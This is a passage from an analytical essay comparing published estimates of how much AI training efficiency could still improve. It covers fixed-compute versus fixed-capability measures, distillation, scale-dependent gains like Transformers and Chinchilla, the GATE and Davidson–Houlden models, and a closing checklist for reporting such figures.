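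The compute needed to run a model has fallen too. Tadepalli cites a study that estimated this decline from the prices of openly available models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. For a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the compute needed fell 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. This rate is relevant to how many copies of a model a developer could run, not to the cost of training it.

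### Models that assume the two measures are equal

Researchers can also fit an equation to models of many sizes and dates, instead of following one level of capability. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), whose lead author was Ho, did this for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), a nearly threefold efficiency gain each year. With updated data, Ho now gives an interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

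The equation includes the assumption that every developer had equally good software at any one time. The economist Parker Whitfill pointed out that the developers with the best methods may also have used the most compute, which would make it hard to tell how much each contributed. Ho accepts that the true rate could be up to nine times slower than his paper's, and calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

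The newer equation that Ho and colleagues fitted to their combined benchmark scale has a simple form:

capability = k × ln C + b

Here C is training compute, k is the slope, and b rises as software improves. If b rises by Δb in a year, capability at fixed compute also rises by Δb, and the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). For the first Llama family, k is 0.18 and Δb is 0.30, so the compute needed falls about fivefold a year. For Llama 2, k is 0.20 and Δb is 0.26, so it falls about fourfold a year.

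Assuming that k stays the same forces the two measures to agree, so the result isn't evidence that they agree in reality. Ho and colleagues say they have too little data to test whether better software changes k. Their estimate of the rate also depends heavily on the method. Their main method gives sixfold a year, an ordinary regression gives 20-fold, and direct comparisons between models give a central estimate of 10-fold, with results ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold.

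Mertens and colleagues make the same assumption on a different scale. They model the log-odds of a correct answer, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. They estimate that improvements shared by all developers multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, a factor of about 3.5 per year. At the same compute, this would raise a model's score from 50% to 67%. That increase is calculated from their fitted line, not measured by comparing two models that used the same compute.

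Their results for the best models suggest that frontier progress is a poor measure of software progress. The compute used for the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period, and they attribute 80 to 90% of frontier performance to compute. They also found hints that larger models gain less from a developer's special techniques. Llama 2 70B was the top scorer at the start of the period and GPT-4.5 at the end. After allowing for release dates, GPT-4.5 was less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's. Across developers, the pattern was not statistically significant. If larger models do gain less, absolute headroom could be smaller than capability-relative headroom, but distillation may explain the pattern instead.

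### Why distillation doesn't raise the frontier

Distillation makes an existing capability cheaper, but the developer of the world's best model has no better model to use as a teacher.

Suppose the best existing model took 1e25 FLOP to train and scores 50 on some test. If distillation works as well as it did for DistilBERT, which took 3% of its teacher's training compute, another developer could come close to this score with 3e23 FLOP. The compute needed for a score near 50 would then have fallen by about 1.5 orders of magnitude. But the best score reachable with 1e25 FLOP would still be 50, so there would be no gain at that amount of compute.

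A developer with only 3e23 FLOP gets a better model than before if someone else has trained the teacher. Distillation raises capability at fixed compute for followers but not for the leader. A series that tracks the model trained with the least compute at each capability level will include this gain, so a forecaster who uses that series to predict what the leader can do with existing chips will overestimate it.

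Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from their data, while Mertens and colleagues kept them and list the use of teacher models among the techniques that make some developers more efficient. Even the best public models may be distilled, since a developer can distill them from a larger model that it keeps private. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.5.

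### Comparisons at the same compute

The clearest example of progress at fixed compute is a pair of OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. Both took the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. Ho converted this improvement into an equivalent increase in compute, using the relation between training compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models. He found that software efficiency had improved by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. Over five years, that is 1.5 to 3.5 OOMs.

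This is the right kind of comparison for absolute headroom, but the conversion is weak. To get the gain over GPT-3's software, we need to know how much compute that software would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's later models used both more compute and better software, so a line through them is probably steeper than the line for GPT-3's software alone, which would make the gain look too small. On the other hand, gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, so some of its advantage may come from using more compute for each answer. If OpenAI trained it on the outputs of larger models, the comparison also leaves out the compute used for those models.

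As further evidence, Ho says models became more capable over the year before he wrote, even though training compute hardly grew. He doesn't quantify this improvement.

The table converts the main results to a common yearly rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2× to 6× a year, but the range comes from a single 2024 study.

| Measurement | What stays fixed | Improvement per year | Interval |
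|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ImageNet | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7 times | Not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, ImageNet | Accuracy | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 8 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss, with parallel curves | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3; 1.5 to 64 with updated data |
| Scher, language models | Capability | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
| Ho and colleagues | Either, with parallel curves | 6 times | 2 to 50 in Ho's summary |
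| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | Either, with parallel curves | About 3.5 times | Not given |
| GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | Training compute | 2 to 5 times | Not given |

Most of these figures leave out some of the work developers do after the main training run, because developers publish little about how much compute it uses. Ho and a colleague estimated separately that the step to early reasoning models improved results on difficult science and mathematics tests as much as about ten times more training compute would have. Ho puts the rate of progress for all kinds of training at about 10 times a year.

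### Improvements that work better at larger scales

If software efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have grown a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two models' designs are not very different. One explanation for such a large gain is better data, as developers moved from raw web pages to carefully chosen and often artificial text. Another is that a few improvements became more valuable as developers used more compute.

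Gundlach and colleagues tested the second explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They first removed recent improvements one at a time from a very small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements were minor. A newer way of representing word order cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, a newer activation function (the formula that sets each neuron's output) cut it by a factor of 1.17, and changing how the learning rate varies during training made less than 5% difference.

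The savings also didn't multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four improvements together, the actual difference was only a factor of 1.33, whereas multiplying the individual results gives 3.4. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Testing improvements one by one can therefore exaggerate each one's contribution.

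They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, which produced the gains of 6.3 times at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times at about 3e16 FLOP. A revised version of the paper gives 7.9 and 29. A Transformer without its recent improvements scaled almost as well as a modern one, so the growing advantage came from the Transformer itself rather than later refinements.

The Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data was another improvement that depends on scale. Developers had been following an earlier rule, from Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, which led them to train large models on too little data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much efficiency this lost from the fitted equations, without training any models. The two rules give almost the same result at around 1e20 FLOP, but at the largest scale in the study the newer one is nearly ten times as efficient.

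They extend these trends to 2e23 FLOP, their figure for the compute frontier in 2025, and estimate that software had improved 21,400-fold relative to an LSTM. The switch to Transformers accounts for a factor of 846 and the Chinchilla rule for nearly 10. Together they make up 91% of the total, measured in orders of magnitude. According to Forethought, the improvement between 2017 and 2025 would have been only 155-fold if developers had stayed at 1e18 FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months along the path developers actually took, but would have doubled only every 13 months at that fixed scale.

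The text of *On the Origin* gives an even smaller improvement at 1e18 FLOP, about 20-fold, which would mean a doubling time of roughly two years. Both numbers support the conclusion that much of the measured progress required more compute, but the 13-month doubling time for fixed hardware is not settled.

We can use the LSTM results to estimate how much the two measures might differ for a real improvement. If the Transformer's gain over the LSTM keeps growing with compute as it did between 1e15 and 3e16 FLOP, an LSTM would need about 18,000 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 2e23 FLOP, a gain of 4.3 OOMs at fixed compute. A Transformer could match an LSTM trained with 2e23 FLOP using only about 2e20 FLOP, which is 1,000 times less, or a saving of 3 OOMs at fixed capability. The gain at fixed compute is therefore over 40% larger in OOMs.

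This calculation extends a line through two points by nearly seven OOMs, so the numbers are only illustrative. The 21,400-fold estimate also relies on a long extrapolation. According to Ho, its largest training runs used about 1e18 FLOP, and its largest LSTM runs used under 1e17. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that they may not have found the best settings for large LSTMs, which few people have studied. Better settings could shrink the Transformer's advantage or change how it grows. The revised paper lowers its estimate of the total improvement between 2012 and 2023 from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold, so the results are sensitive to details of the analysis even before anyone tests them at larger scales.

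An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, put the Transformer's advantage lower, at a factor of 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 46), equivalent to nearly two years of software progress. It estimated one factor for all scales, so it could not have shown the advantage growing with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

Some of the improvements that *On the Origin* treats as independent of scale may depend on it. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some parts of the network process each token, which reduces the computation needed. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a twofold saving in training compute at every scale. Forethought cites two other papers that found larger savings, one of 20 times at 1e20 FLOP and the other of 7 times at 1e22. In both, the saving grew with compute. The estimates differ, but if either is right, *On the Origin* understates how much progress depends on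 scale.

Experiments on a larger model support the same conclusion. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) describes tests that he and colleagues ran on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three improvements that help at any scale together made training 3.5 times as efficient. Other studies credit improvements that need a large scale, mainly the Transformer, with efficiency gains of 10 to 50 times or more. However, Josephson's team tested only one model size and relied on the literature to decide which improvements depend on scale. Their 3.5 figure also includes FlashAttention, which, according to Gundlach and colleagues, saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations.

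### Whether a saving of 2 OOMs counts against large headroom

Davidson and Houlden cited past progress as a reason to doubt their own estimate of absolute headroom. Epoch AI had found that the compute needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell by about 2 OOMs in three years, and it had no examples of a much larger saving over any period. A further gain of 4 to 10 OOMs beyond human learning would be far more than anyone had achieved.

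In the online discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether the figure referred to GPT-2's level of performance. If so, it measured progress "downwards", where less improvement should be possible, and gave little information about the "upwards" limit that the paper was estimating. A co-author replied that he hadn't appreciated this and agreed that it weakened the case against a large upper bound. He knew of no data on upward progress, but suggested that researchers could get some by training the best model possible today with GPT-2's or GPT-3's compute, then estimating how much compute the original software would have needed to match it. Ho's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b is a rough version of this test, and its result of 1.5 to 3.5 OOMs is not clearly larger than the downward figure.

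The reader was right about which measure the evidence concerns. But the 2 OOMs would be weak evidence even about capability-relative headroom, because a short series can end for reasons unrelated to any limit. Once a model as good as GPT-2 is cheap to train, few people have a reason to make it cheaper. Mertens and colleagues' unpublished result, an 8,000-fold (3.9 OOM) fall in compute, also suggests that larger savings at fixed capability are possible. Some of that fall may come from distillation, and 15% is a low score, so the result doesn't show that the compute for more demanding work could fall as far.

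The reader also pointed out that technologies do sometimes improve this much, since the cost of a transistor fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. The author thought this a great example but noted that transistors started much worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas the estimate for AI starts from the brain. When he raised the upper bound from 10 to 16 OOMs above human learning, the chance of fitting more than ten years of progress into one rose from about 15% to roughly 25%. So the choice of measure affects the forecast, though mostly for the largest explosions.

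Davidson and Houlden ran into the same difficulty when they estimated r, the returns to research effort. Some of their evidence came from computer vision, where the faster estimate is that efficiency doubled every 9 months. Developers were using increasing amounts of compute during those years, and software might have improved more slowly on fixed hardware. To allow for this, Davidson and Houlden used OpenAI's 16 months as a stand-in for the fixed-hardware doubling time. For a given growth in research effort, r is proportional to the rate of software progress, so replacing 9 months with 16 reduces r by 44%. This is enough to lower r from 1.6, at which progress speeds up, to 0.9, at which it slows down.

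But OpenAI's series held accuracy fixed, not hardware. By 2019 its models used 44 times less compute than AlexNet. A fixed-hardware series would have kept AlexNet's compute and measured how accurate the models became. If improvements worked better at larger scales, OpenAI's series would underestimate progress on fixed hardware, because its models kept getting smaller. If vision models followed the same pattern as the LSTM calculation above, 16 months at fixed capability would correspond to about 11 months at fixed compute. Nobody has shown that they do, and because the interval around the 9-month estimate is wide, the gap between 9 and 16 months may be partly noise. An adjustment for fixed hardware may well be right, but we can't work out its size from these two estimates.

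### What past progress can bound

A measured reduction in compute gives a minimum for the headroom at the start of the series. If the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold, capability-relative headroom at that accuracy was at least 1.6 OOMs in 2012. The reduction doesn't set a maximum for that headroom, and we can't infer from it how much was left in 2019.

The rates are more useful for estimating how long a given amount of headroom would last. If software has to improve by 4 OOMs to match the brain's training efficiency, doing so would take more than eight years at threefold a year and four years at tenfold. A slowdown could be a sign that a limit is near. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found no clear slowdown after the Transformer appeared, but its data end in 2023, and its equation combines many levels of capability. Progress at one level could be running out while new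 improvements at higher levels keep the average up.

Scale dependence makes it harder to predict progress on fixed hardware, and Forethought argues that it could change the forecast in either direction. Software would have improved more slowly in the past if compute had stayed constant, so we might expect slower progress in a software intelligence explosion. But larger amounts of compute may also make new kinds of improvement possible. Someone who had only trained models with 1e15 FLOP would have seen a modest advantage for Transformers and had no reason to expect a large one at larger scales. Similarly, an explosion that began with 1e32 FLOP might yield many improvements that don't work at 1e27.

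Davidson and Houlden's estimate applies to a developer with 1e28 FLOP, ten OOMs more than the largest training run in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. The Transformer's growing advantage at small scales suggests that absolute headroom could exceed capability-relative headroom. But it doesn't show how large the difference would be at 1e28 FLOP, or whether the next important improvement will behave like the Transformer or like distillation.

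Forecasts depend heavily on which historical rate they use. Tadepalli modelled a software intelligence explosion using an average of four measured rates, which ranged from 9% to about threefold a year. Explosions occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The 9% figure, from *On the Origin*, counts only improvements that don't depend on scale. It underestimates progress on fixed hardware, because scale-dependent improvements still help a developer whose compute never changes. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for most of the gain at a constant 1e18 FLOP, but a developer can make that switch only once.

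## Putting published estimates on a common footing

Published figures for how far AI software could still improve range from about 1 to 22 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Much of this spread comes from differences in what people measured. The figures start from software of different dates and hold different things fixed, and some are forecasts of future progress rather than estimates of its upper limit.

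Besides Forethought's essay on physical limits and Davidson and Houlden's paper, three computer models of AI progress are relevant. *GATE*, which models AI automation and the economy, includes an explicit maximum for software efficiency. Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy simulates how long AI would take to go from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will take over coding and then the rest of AI research, and how fast it will improve after that.

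| Source | Figure | Starting software and compute | Reference capability | Direction | Training or runtime | Unit | Limit or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, essay on physical limits | About 12 OOMs (13 in an earlier version) | GPT-6, assumed to take 1e29 FLOP | Not stated | Not stated | Training | Effective compute | Limit |
| Davidson and Houlden | 6 to 16 OOMs | First ASARA, assumed to take 1e28 FLOP | ASARA and above | Upwards | Training | Training efficiency | Limit |
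| Davidson and Houlden, earlier start | 9 to 19 OOMs | About five years before full automation; compute not stated | Not stated | Upwards | Training | Training efficiency | Limit |
| Online discussion of their paper | Top raised to 22 OOMs | First ASARA, 1e28 FLOP | ASARA and above | Upwards | Training | Training efficiency | Limit |
| Erdil and Barnett, as Davidson and Houlden report them | No more than about 1 OOM | Start of an explosion; compute not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Algorithmic progress | Forecast |
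| Open Philanthropy | No ceiling in its short summary | 2020 software | AI that can do all cognitive tasks | Both, treated as equivalent | Training | Effective compute | Neither |
| *GATE* | 4 OOMs in its table, 5 in its text (range 1.7 to 8) | Start of 2025, any amount of compute | None, the same at every level | Both, treated as equivalent | Both | Effective FLOP per FLOP | Limit for current deep learning |
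| AI Futures Project | Not stated | AI that can do all AI research | "Limits of intelligence" | Upwards | Not stated | Capability | Limit |

### Estimates that share their parts

The 12 OOMs in Forethought's essay and the 6 to 16 in Davidson and Houlden's paper are nearly the same estimate, so their agreement is no reason to trust either figure more. Both add the gap between AI and human learning to a further gain beyond human learning, and both take the further gain from Davidson's list of possible improvements. The essay puts the gap at 5 OOMs and the further gain at 4 to 10, for a total of 9 to 15 and a midpoint of 12. If the essay started from 1e28 FLOP, as Davidson and Houlden do, instead of 1e29, the gap would shrink to 4 OOMs and the midpoint to 11, which is also the midpoint of 6 to 16.

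The earlier version of the essay gave 13 OOMs because it put the gain beyond human learning at 4 to 12 OOMs. A reader of Davidson and Houlden's paper later pointed out that the upper bounds on the list add up to 14, not 12. The earlier version also gave totals of up to 33 OOMs, with 13 from software and the rest from better chips and much greater chip production, some of it powered by solar energy collected in space.

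Davidson and Houlden's 9 to 19 OOMs is the same estimate as their 6 to 16, counted from an earlier date. The earlier start makes it less clear what amount of compute the estimate holds fixed, because in this version of the simulation the developer's compute grows roughly 4,000-fold (12 doublings) over the first five years. Absolute headroom could differ between the beginning and end of that period, and they don't specify which point they mean.

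The 22 OOMs come from the online discussion, where the co-author tested a higher limit by setting the upper bound on the gain beyond human learning at 16 OOMs. Adding the gap between ASARA and human learning, at its upper bound of 6 OOMs, makes 22. The 16 in "6 to 16" is a different figure, because it already includes that gap. The higher limit hardly changed the chance of fitting three years of progress into one, but it raised the chance of fitting more than fifteen years into four months from about zero to about 10%. The co-author thought 16 OOMs beyond human learning was a reasonable value to use, though it seemed too high to him.

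Erdil and Barnett's figure is the only forecast in the table, and it could be right even if the limit is 16 OOMs away. It is better compared with Davidson and Houlden's forecast of how much progress an explosion would produce. They give a 57% chance of at least three years of AI progress within a single year, which is 3 OOMs of effective compute at recent rates. The figures to compare are then 1 OOM and 3, which are much closer than 1 and 16.

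### Ceilings inside models

Modellers have to choose a ceiling to keep software from improving without limit in their models, even with little evidence about where that ceiling is. The choice also affects projected progress long before software reaches it.

*GATE* sets software efficiency, S, to 1 at the start of 2025 and gives it a maximum, S_max. It then multiplies the growth rate that software would otherwise have by the share of the distance still to go:

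share remaining = 1 − log S / log S_max

Suppose software has become ten times as efficient as it was in 2025. Growth would then have slowed to 41% of its unrestricted rate if S_max is 50, the bottom of *GATE*'s range, and to 88% if S_max is 100 million, the top.

In *GATE*, S multiplies all compute, for both training and running AI, by the same factor at every level of capability, so the two measures of headroom are equal by definition. But all three arguments for the value of S_max concern the compute needed for a fixed capability.

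The first argument estimates the least compute that could train an image classifier. *GATE* takes a theoretical minimum of 40,000 parameters and assumes 400,000 pieces of training data, equivalent to one image for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Training would then take about 1e11 FLOP, more than 10 OOMs less than the 4e21 FLOP used to train a leading classifier. This difference applies only to image recognition.

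The second argument compares the brain's 1e24 FLOP of lifetime learning with 1e36 FLOP, Davidson's 2023 median estimate for training AI that can do all cognitive tasks. This puts 2020 software 12 OOMs from the brain. Forethought's essay also gives 12 OOMs, but for the distance from GPT-6 to the limit. *GATE* starts from 2025, so five years of progress should be subtracted. At the 0.4 OOMs a year that *GATE* uses for past progress, that is 2 OOMs, which leaves 10.

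The third argument is that software has improved by about 4 OOMs since 2014 and has a better than even chance of improving by another 4. This forecast implies that the median estimate of the ceiling should be above 4 OOMs. Yet of the three arguments, it is the closest to the default values of 4 and 5, which are far below the 10 and 12 from the other two arguments.

We can check *GATE*'s default S_max of 10,000 against the human brain. *GATE* assumes that training AI able to do every task takes about 3e36 FLOP of effective compute, so with this S_max it would always take at least 3e32 FLOP of physical compute. At the default settings, extra runtime compute can replace up to 2.5 OOMs of this, which still leaves 1e30 FLOP, as much as a million human lifetimes of learning at 1e24 FLOP each. If the brain estimate is right, an S_max of 10,000 can't be the limit for all possible software. However,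 *GATE* describes S_max as a maximum for the current paradigm of deep learning, and anyone who quotes the figure should include that condition.

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy also treats the two directions as equivalent. It defines software progress as a reduction in the compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks or, "equivalently", an increase in effective compute. Its best-known number is a gap of 4 OOMs, with a plausible range of 1 to 8. The gap is how much more effective compute a developer needs for AI that can do every cognitive task than for AI that can do a fifth of them. It has the same unit as headroom, but it is a distance along one curve, because both amounts are for the same software, while headroom is a distance between two curves. A developer could therefore cross the gap by buying more chips, without improving the software.

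The last stage of the AI Futures Project's model levels off at the limits of intelligence, and the project defines earlier milestones in terms of human ability. For example, a superintelligent AI researcher surpasses the best human researcher at an AI company by twice the gap between the best and the median. Davidson and Houlden very roughly estimate that this milestone is about 6 OOMs of effective compute above ASARA, and that superintelligence in every field is perhaps another 4 OOMs higher. The AI Futures Project finds that the limits usually have little effect on the time to superintelligence. On Davidson and Houlden's conversion, the model's ceiling would therefore usually be more than 10 OOMs above ASARA.

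### Reading a figure in the wrong direction

Converting compute into brain time makes it easier to see when someone has misread absolute headroom as a possible reduction in training compute. The table treats Davidson and Houlden's figures, and the higher figure from the online discussion, as reductions in the 1e28 FLOP for training ASARA. The last column shows how long a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s would take to do the remaining computation.

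| Supposed reduction | Training compute left | Equivalent brain activity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 OOMs | 1e22 FLOP | 116 days |
| 11 OOMs | 1e17 FLOP | 100 seconds |
| 16 OOMs | 1e12 FLOP | 1 millisecond |
| 22 OOMs | 1e6 FLOP | 1 nanosecond |

The first row isn't obviously impossible. An AI that learned to do research with 116 days' worth of brain activity would use a hundredth of the compute of a thirty-year human education, and several of the listed improvements on human learning could save that much. Someone who has seen only the bottom of the range may therefore not notice the mistake. In the second row, the AI would have to learn everything with the computation a brain does while a person reads a page or two. In the third, it would have only the computation a brain does in a tenth of the time it takes for a single step of processing.

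The same test works for other estimates. Reducing the 1e29 FLOP in Forethought's essay by 12 OOMs would also leave 1e17 FLOP, equivalent to 100 seconds of brain activity. The essay doesn't specify a direction for the 12 OOMs, but this result makes it hard to interpret them as a possible reduction in the compute needed for one capability.

The opposite mistake is to quote the gap between AI and human learning as the total headroom. Davidson and Houlden's summary first gives about 4 OOMs of improvement before AI training matches human learning, and a reader who stops there will miss the improvement possible beyond that point. Two people could then quote different figures from the same paper, one 4 OOMs and the other 16, and wrongly think they disagree about the limits of software.

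The gap is only a lower bound on how far the compute for human-level AI could fall, but *GATE* uses it in its second argument to estimate the maximum for software. This mistake doesn't lower *GATE*'s final number, because *GATE* chooses a default well below the gap.

People designing a cap on training compute should likewise prepare for at least the 2 to 6 OOMs. If the gap is 4 OOMs, a cap just below 1e24 FLOP might still not be safe.

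### Whether the two stages can be added

Davidson and Houlden and the Forethought essay both add a first stage, from AI to human learning, to a second stage, from human learning to the limit. To see when this is correct, let B(K) be the compute that a human-like learner needs to reach capability K. Then

log₁₀[ F₀⁻¹(K) / F∗⁻¹(K) ] = log₁₀[ F₀⁻¹(K) / B(K) ] + log₁₀[ B(K) / F∗⁻¹(K) ]

The left side is the total distance between today's software and the best possible software. The two terms on the right are the stages, and they add up to that distance because B(K) cancels, which happens only if K is the same in both terms.

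The two stages in the published sum use different values of K, since the first applies at the level of a human expert and the second above it. To get absolute headroom at 1e28 FLOP, we would have to measure both stages at the highest capability that the best software could reach with that much compute. Nobody knows how well a human-like learner would do at that level.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute and that human level is a score of 100. The software that trains ASARA reaches 100 with 1e28 FLOP and gains 10 points for each further OOM of compute. A human-like learner reaches 100 with 1e24 FLOP. The best possible software needs 7 OOMs less compute than the human-like learner at every score, which is the middle of the 4 to 10 range. At human level, the first stage is therefore 4 OOMs and the second is 7, and the published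 method adds them to get 11. The true absolute headroom depends on how many points the human-like learner gains for each OOM.

| Human-like learner's gain per OOM | Best score with 1e28 FLOP | First stage at that score | Second stage | Absolute headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 188 | 1.8 OOMs | 7 OOMs | 8.8 OOMs |
| 10 points | 210 | 4 OOMs | 7 OOMs | 11 OOMs |
| 12 points | 232 | 6.2 OOMs | 7 OOMs | 13.2 OOMs |

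The published method is right only when the lines have the same slope. If the human-like learner improves 20% faster or slower with extra compute than ASARA's software does, the answer changes by 2.2 OOMs. We can't tell which row is most accurate, because a human lifetime gives only one point on the learner's line.

The example also shares a flaw with the published sum. In all three rows, the best software reaches human level with 1e17 FLOP, or 100 seconds of brain activity. If that is impossible, the best software can't be 7 OOMs ahead of a human-like learner at human level, even if it is 7 OOMs ahead at some higher level. In that case, the second stage must grow with capability. Davidson and Houlden seem to accept this, since they think the limits on reducing compute could be much smaller than the limits on raising capability.

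If the second stage grows, its size depends on how far above human level we measure it. Most of the listed improvements start from a person's education, which takes 1e24 FLOP. The developer has 10,000 times as much compute and could reach a higher capability, where the second stage might be larger than 4 to 10 OOMs. The first stage might be smaller at that capability, so we don't know whether the total is too high or too low.

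Adding the ends of the two ranges also overstates the uncertainty, as it does with the seven gains. If the stages are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, the total has a 90% chance of being between about 7.5 and 14.5 OOMs.

### From orders of magnitude to doublings of software

Davidson and Houlden convert their estimate twice before using it in the simulation. They first treat each order of magnitude of training efficiency as one year of AI progress, at the recent pace of about tenfold a year, which gives 6 to 16 years. In a footnote, they then convert years into doublings at four a year, which puts the ceiling 24 to 64 doublings away.

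A tenfold increase is only about 3.3 doublings, and four doublings are a factor of 16. The higher rate, four doublings a year, does fit some of their other assumptions. They start from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every 8 or 9 months, and shorten this to 6 months to include improvements made after the main training run. Software then contributes two doublings of effective compute a year. If growth in physical compute contributes as much, the total is four.

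These are doublings of training efficiency, but the simulation measures software in doublings of parallel copies. By Davidson and Houlden's estimates, one doubling of training efficiency equals about two doublings of parallel copies. About 1.5 of these come from the model doing more useful work per FLOP when it is trained with twice the effective compute, and the other 0.5 comes from running the model with less compute.

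The simulation applies this conversion to the speed of recent progress, so it assumes that software has been doubling every 3 months instead of every 6. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy has software doubling about once a year. Higher estimates of progress explain part of this fourfold increase in speed, but a factor of two comes from the change of unit.

The distance to the ceiling needs the same conversion. On their assumptions, a year of AI progress equals two years of software progress. At one doubling every 3 months, that is eight software doublings, twice as many as in the footnote.

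| Training efficiency | Years of AI progress | Doublings, using the footnote's four a year | Doublings of software, at eight a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 OOMs | 6 | 24 | 48 |
| 11 OOMs | 11 | 44 | 88 |
| 16 OOMs | 16 | 64 | 128 |

The footnote's rate is inconsistent with the published results. If the ceiling were at most 64 doublings away and each year of AI progress took eight doublings, no simulation could produce more than eight years of progress. Yet Davidson and Houlden report an 18% chance of at least ten years of progress within a single year. Their calculation must therefore use a different rate either for the ceiling or for the years it reports.

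Anyone who reuses the published equations has to choose which rate to use. With a ceiling 44 doublings away and median values for everything else, the equations give about 26 doublings in the first year after ASARA, or a little over three years of AI progress at eight doublings a year. With a ceiling 88 doublings away, they give about 35 doublings, or nearly four and a half years. The difference in total progress is larger, with five and a half years possible under the first ceiling and eleven under the second.

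The change of unit can also exaggerate an estimate. In the last column of the table, 128 doublings are more than 38 OOMs. This number measures how useful more capable AI would be for research; Davidson and Houlden don't expect anyone to run 1e38 times as many copies of ASARA on the same chips. The AI Futures Project considers parallel workers "a much less natural unit" than the quality of an AI's research taste, meaning how well it chooses and interprets experiments. Its own unit avoids this conversion but makes its results harder to compare with estimates in OOMs of compute.

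### A checklist for stating or reading a figure

Stated in full, Davidson and Houlden's main estimate would be: "With training compute fixed at 1e28 FLOP, the best possible software could produce an AI as capable as the software that first trains ASARA would produce with 6 to 16 OOMs more compute. This is a limit, not a forecast." To state or read any other figure with the same precision:

1. Give the date of the starting software and the training compute it uses.
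2. Specify what stays fixed. If it is capability, define the capability. If it is compute, give the amount.
3. Specify whether the figure is for training a model or for running it.
4. Give the unit. For years, doublings or copies, also give the rate for converting them into OOMs of training compute.
5. Specify whether the figure is a limit, an amount known to be possible, or a forecast, and whether it covers all possible software or only the current kind.
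6. If the figure is a sum, check that every part applies at the same capability.
7. Subtract the figure from the starting compute and convert what remains into brain time. If the result is a few seconds, the figure is very unlikely to be a possible fall in the cost of human-level AI.
8. Before counting two similar figures as independent evidence, check whether one borrows from the other.
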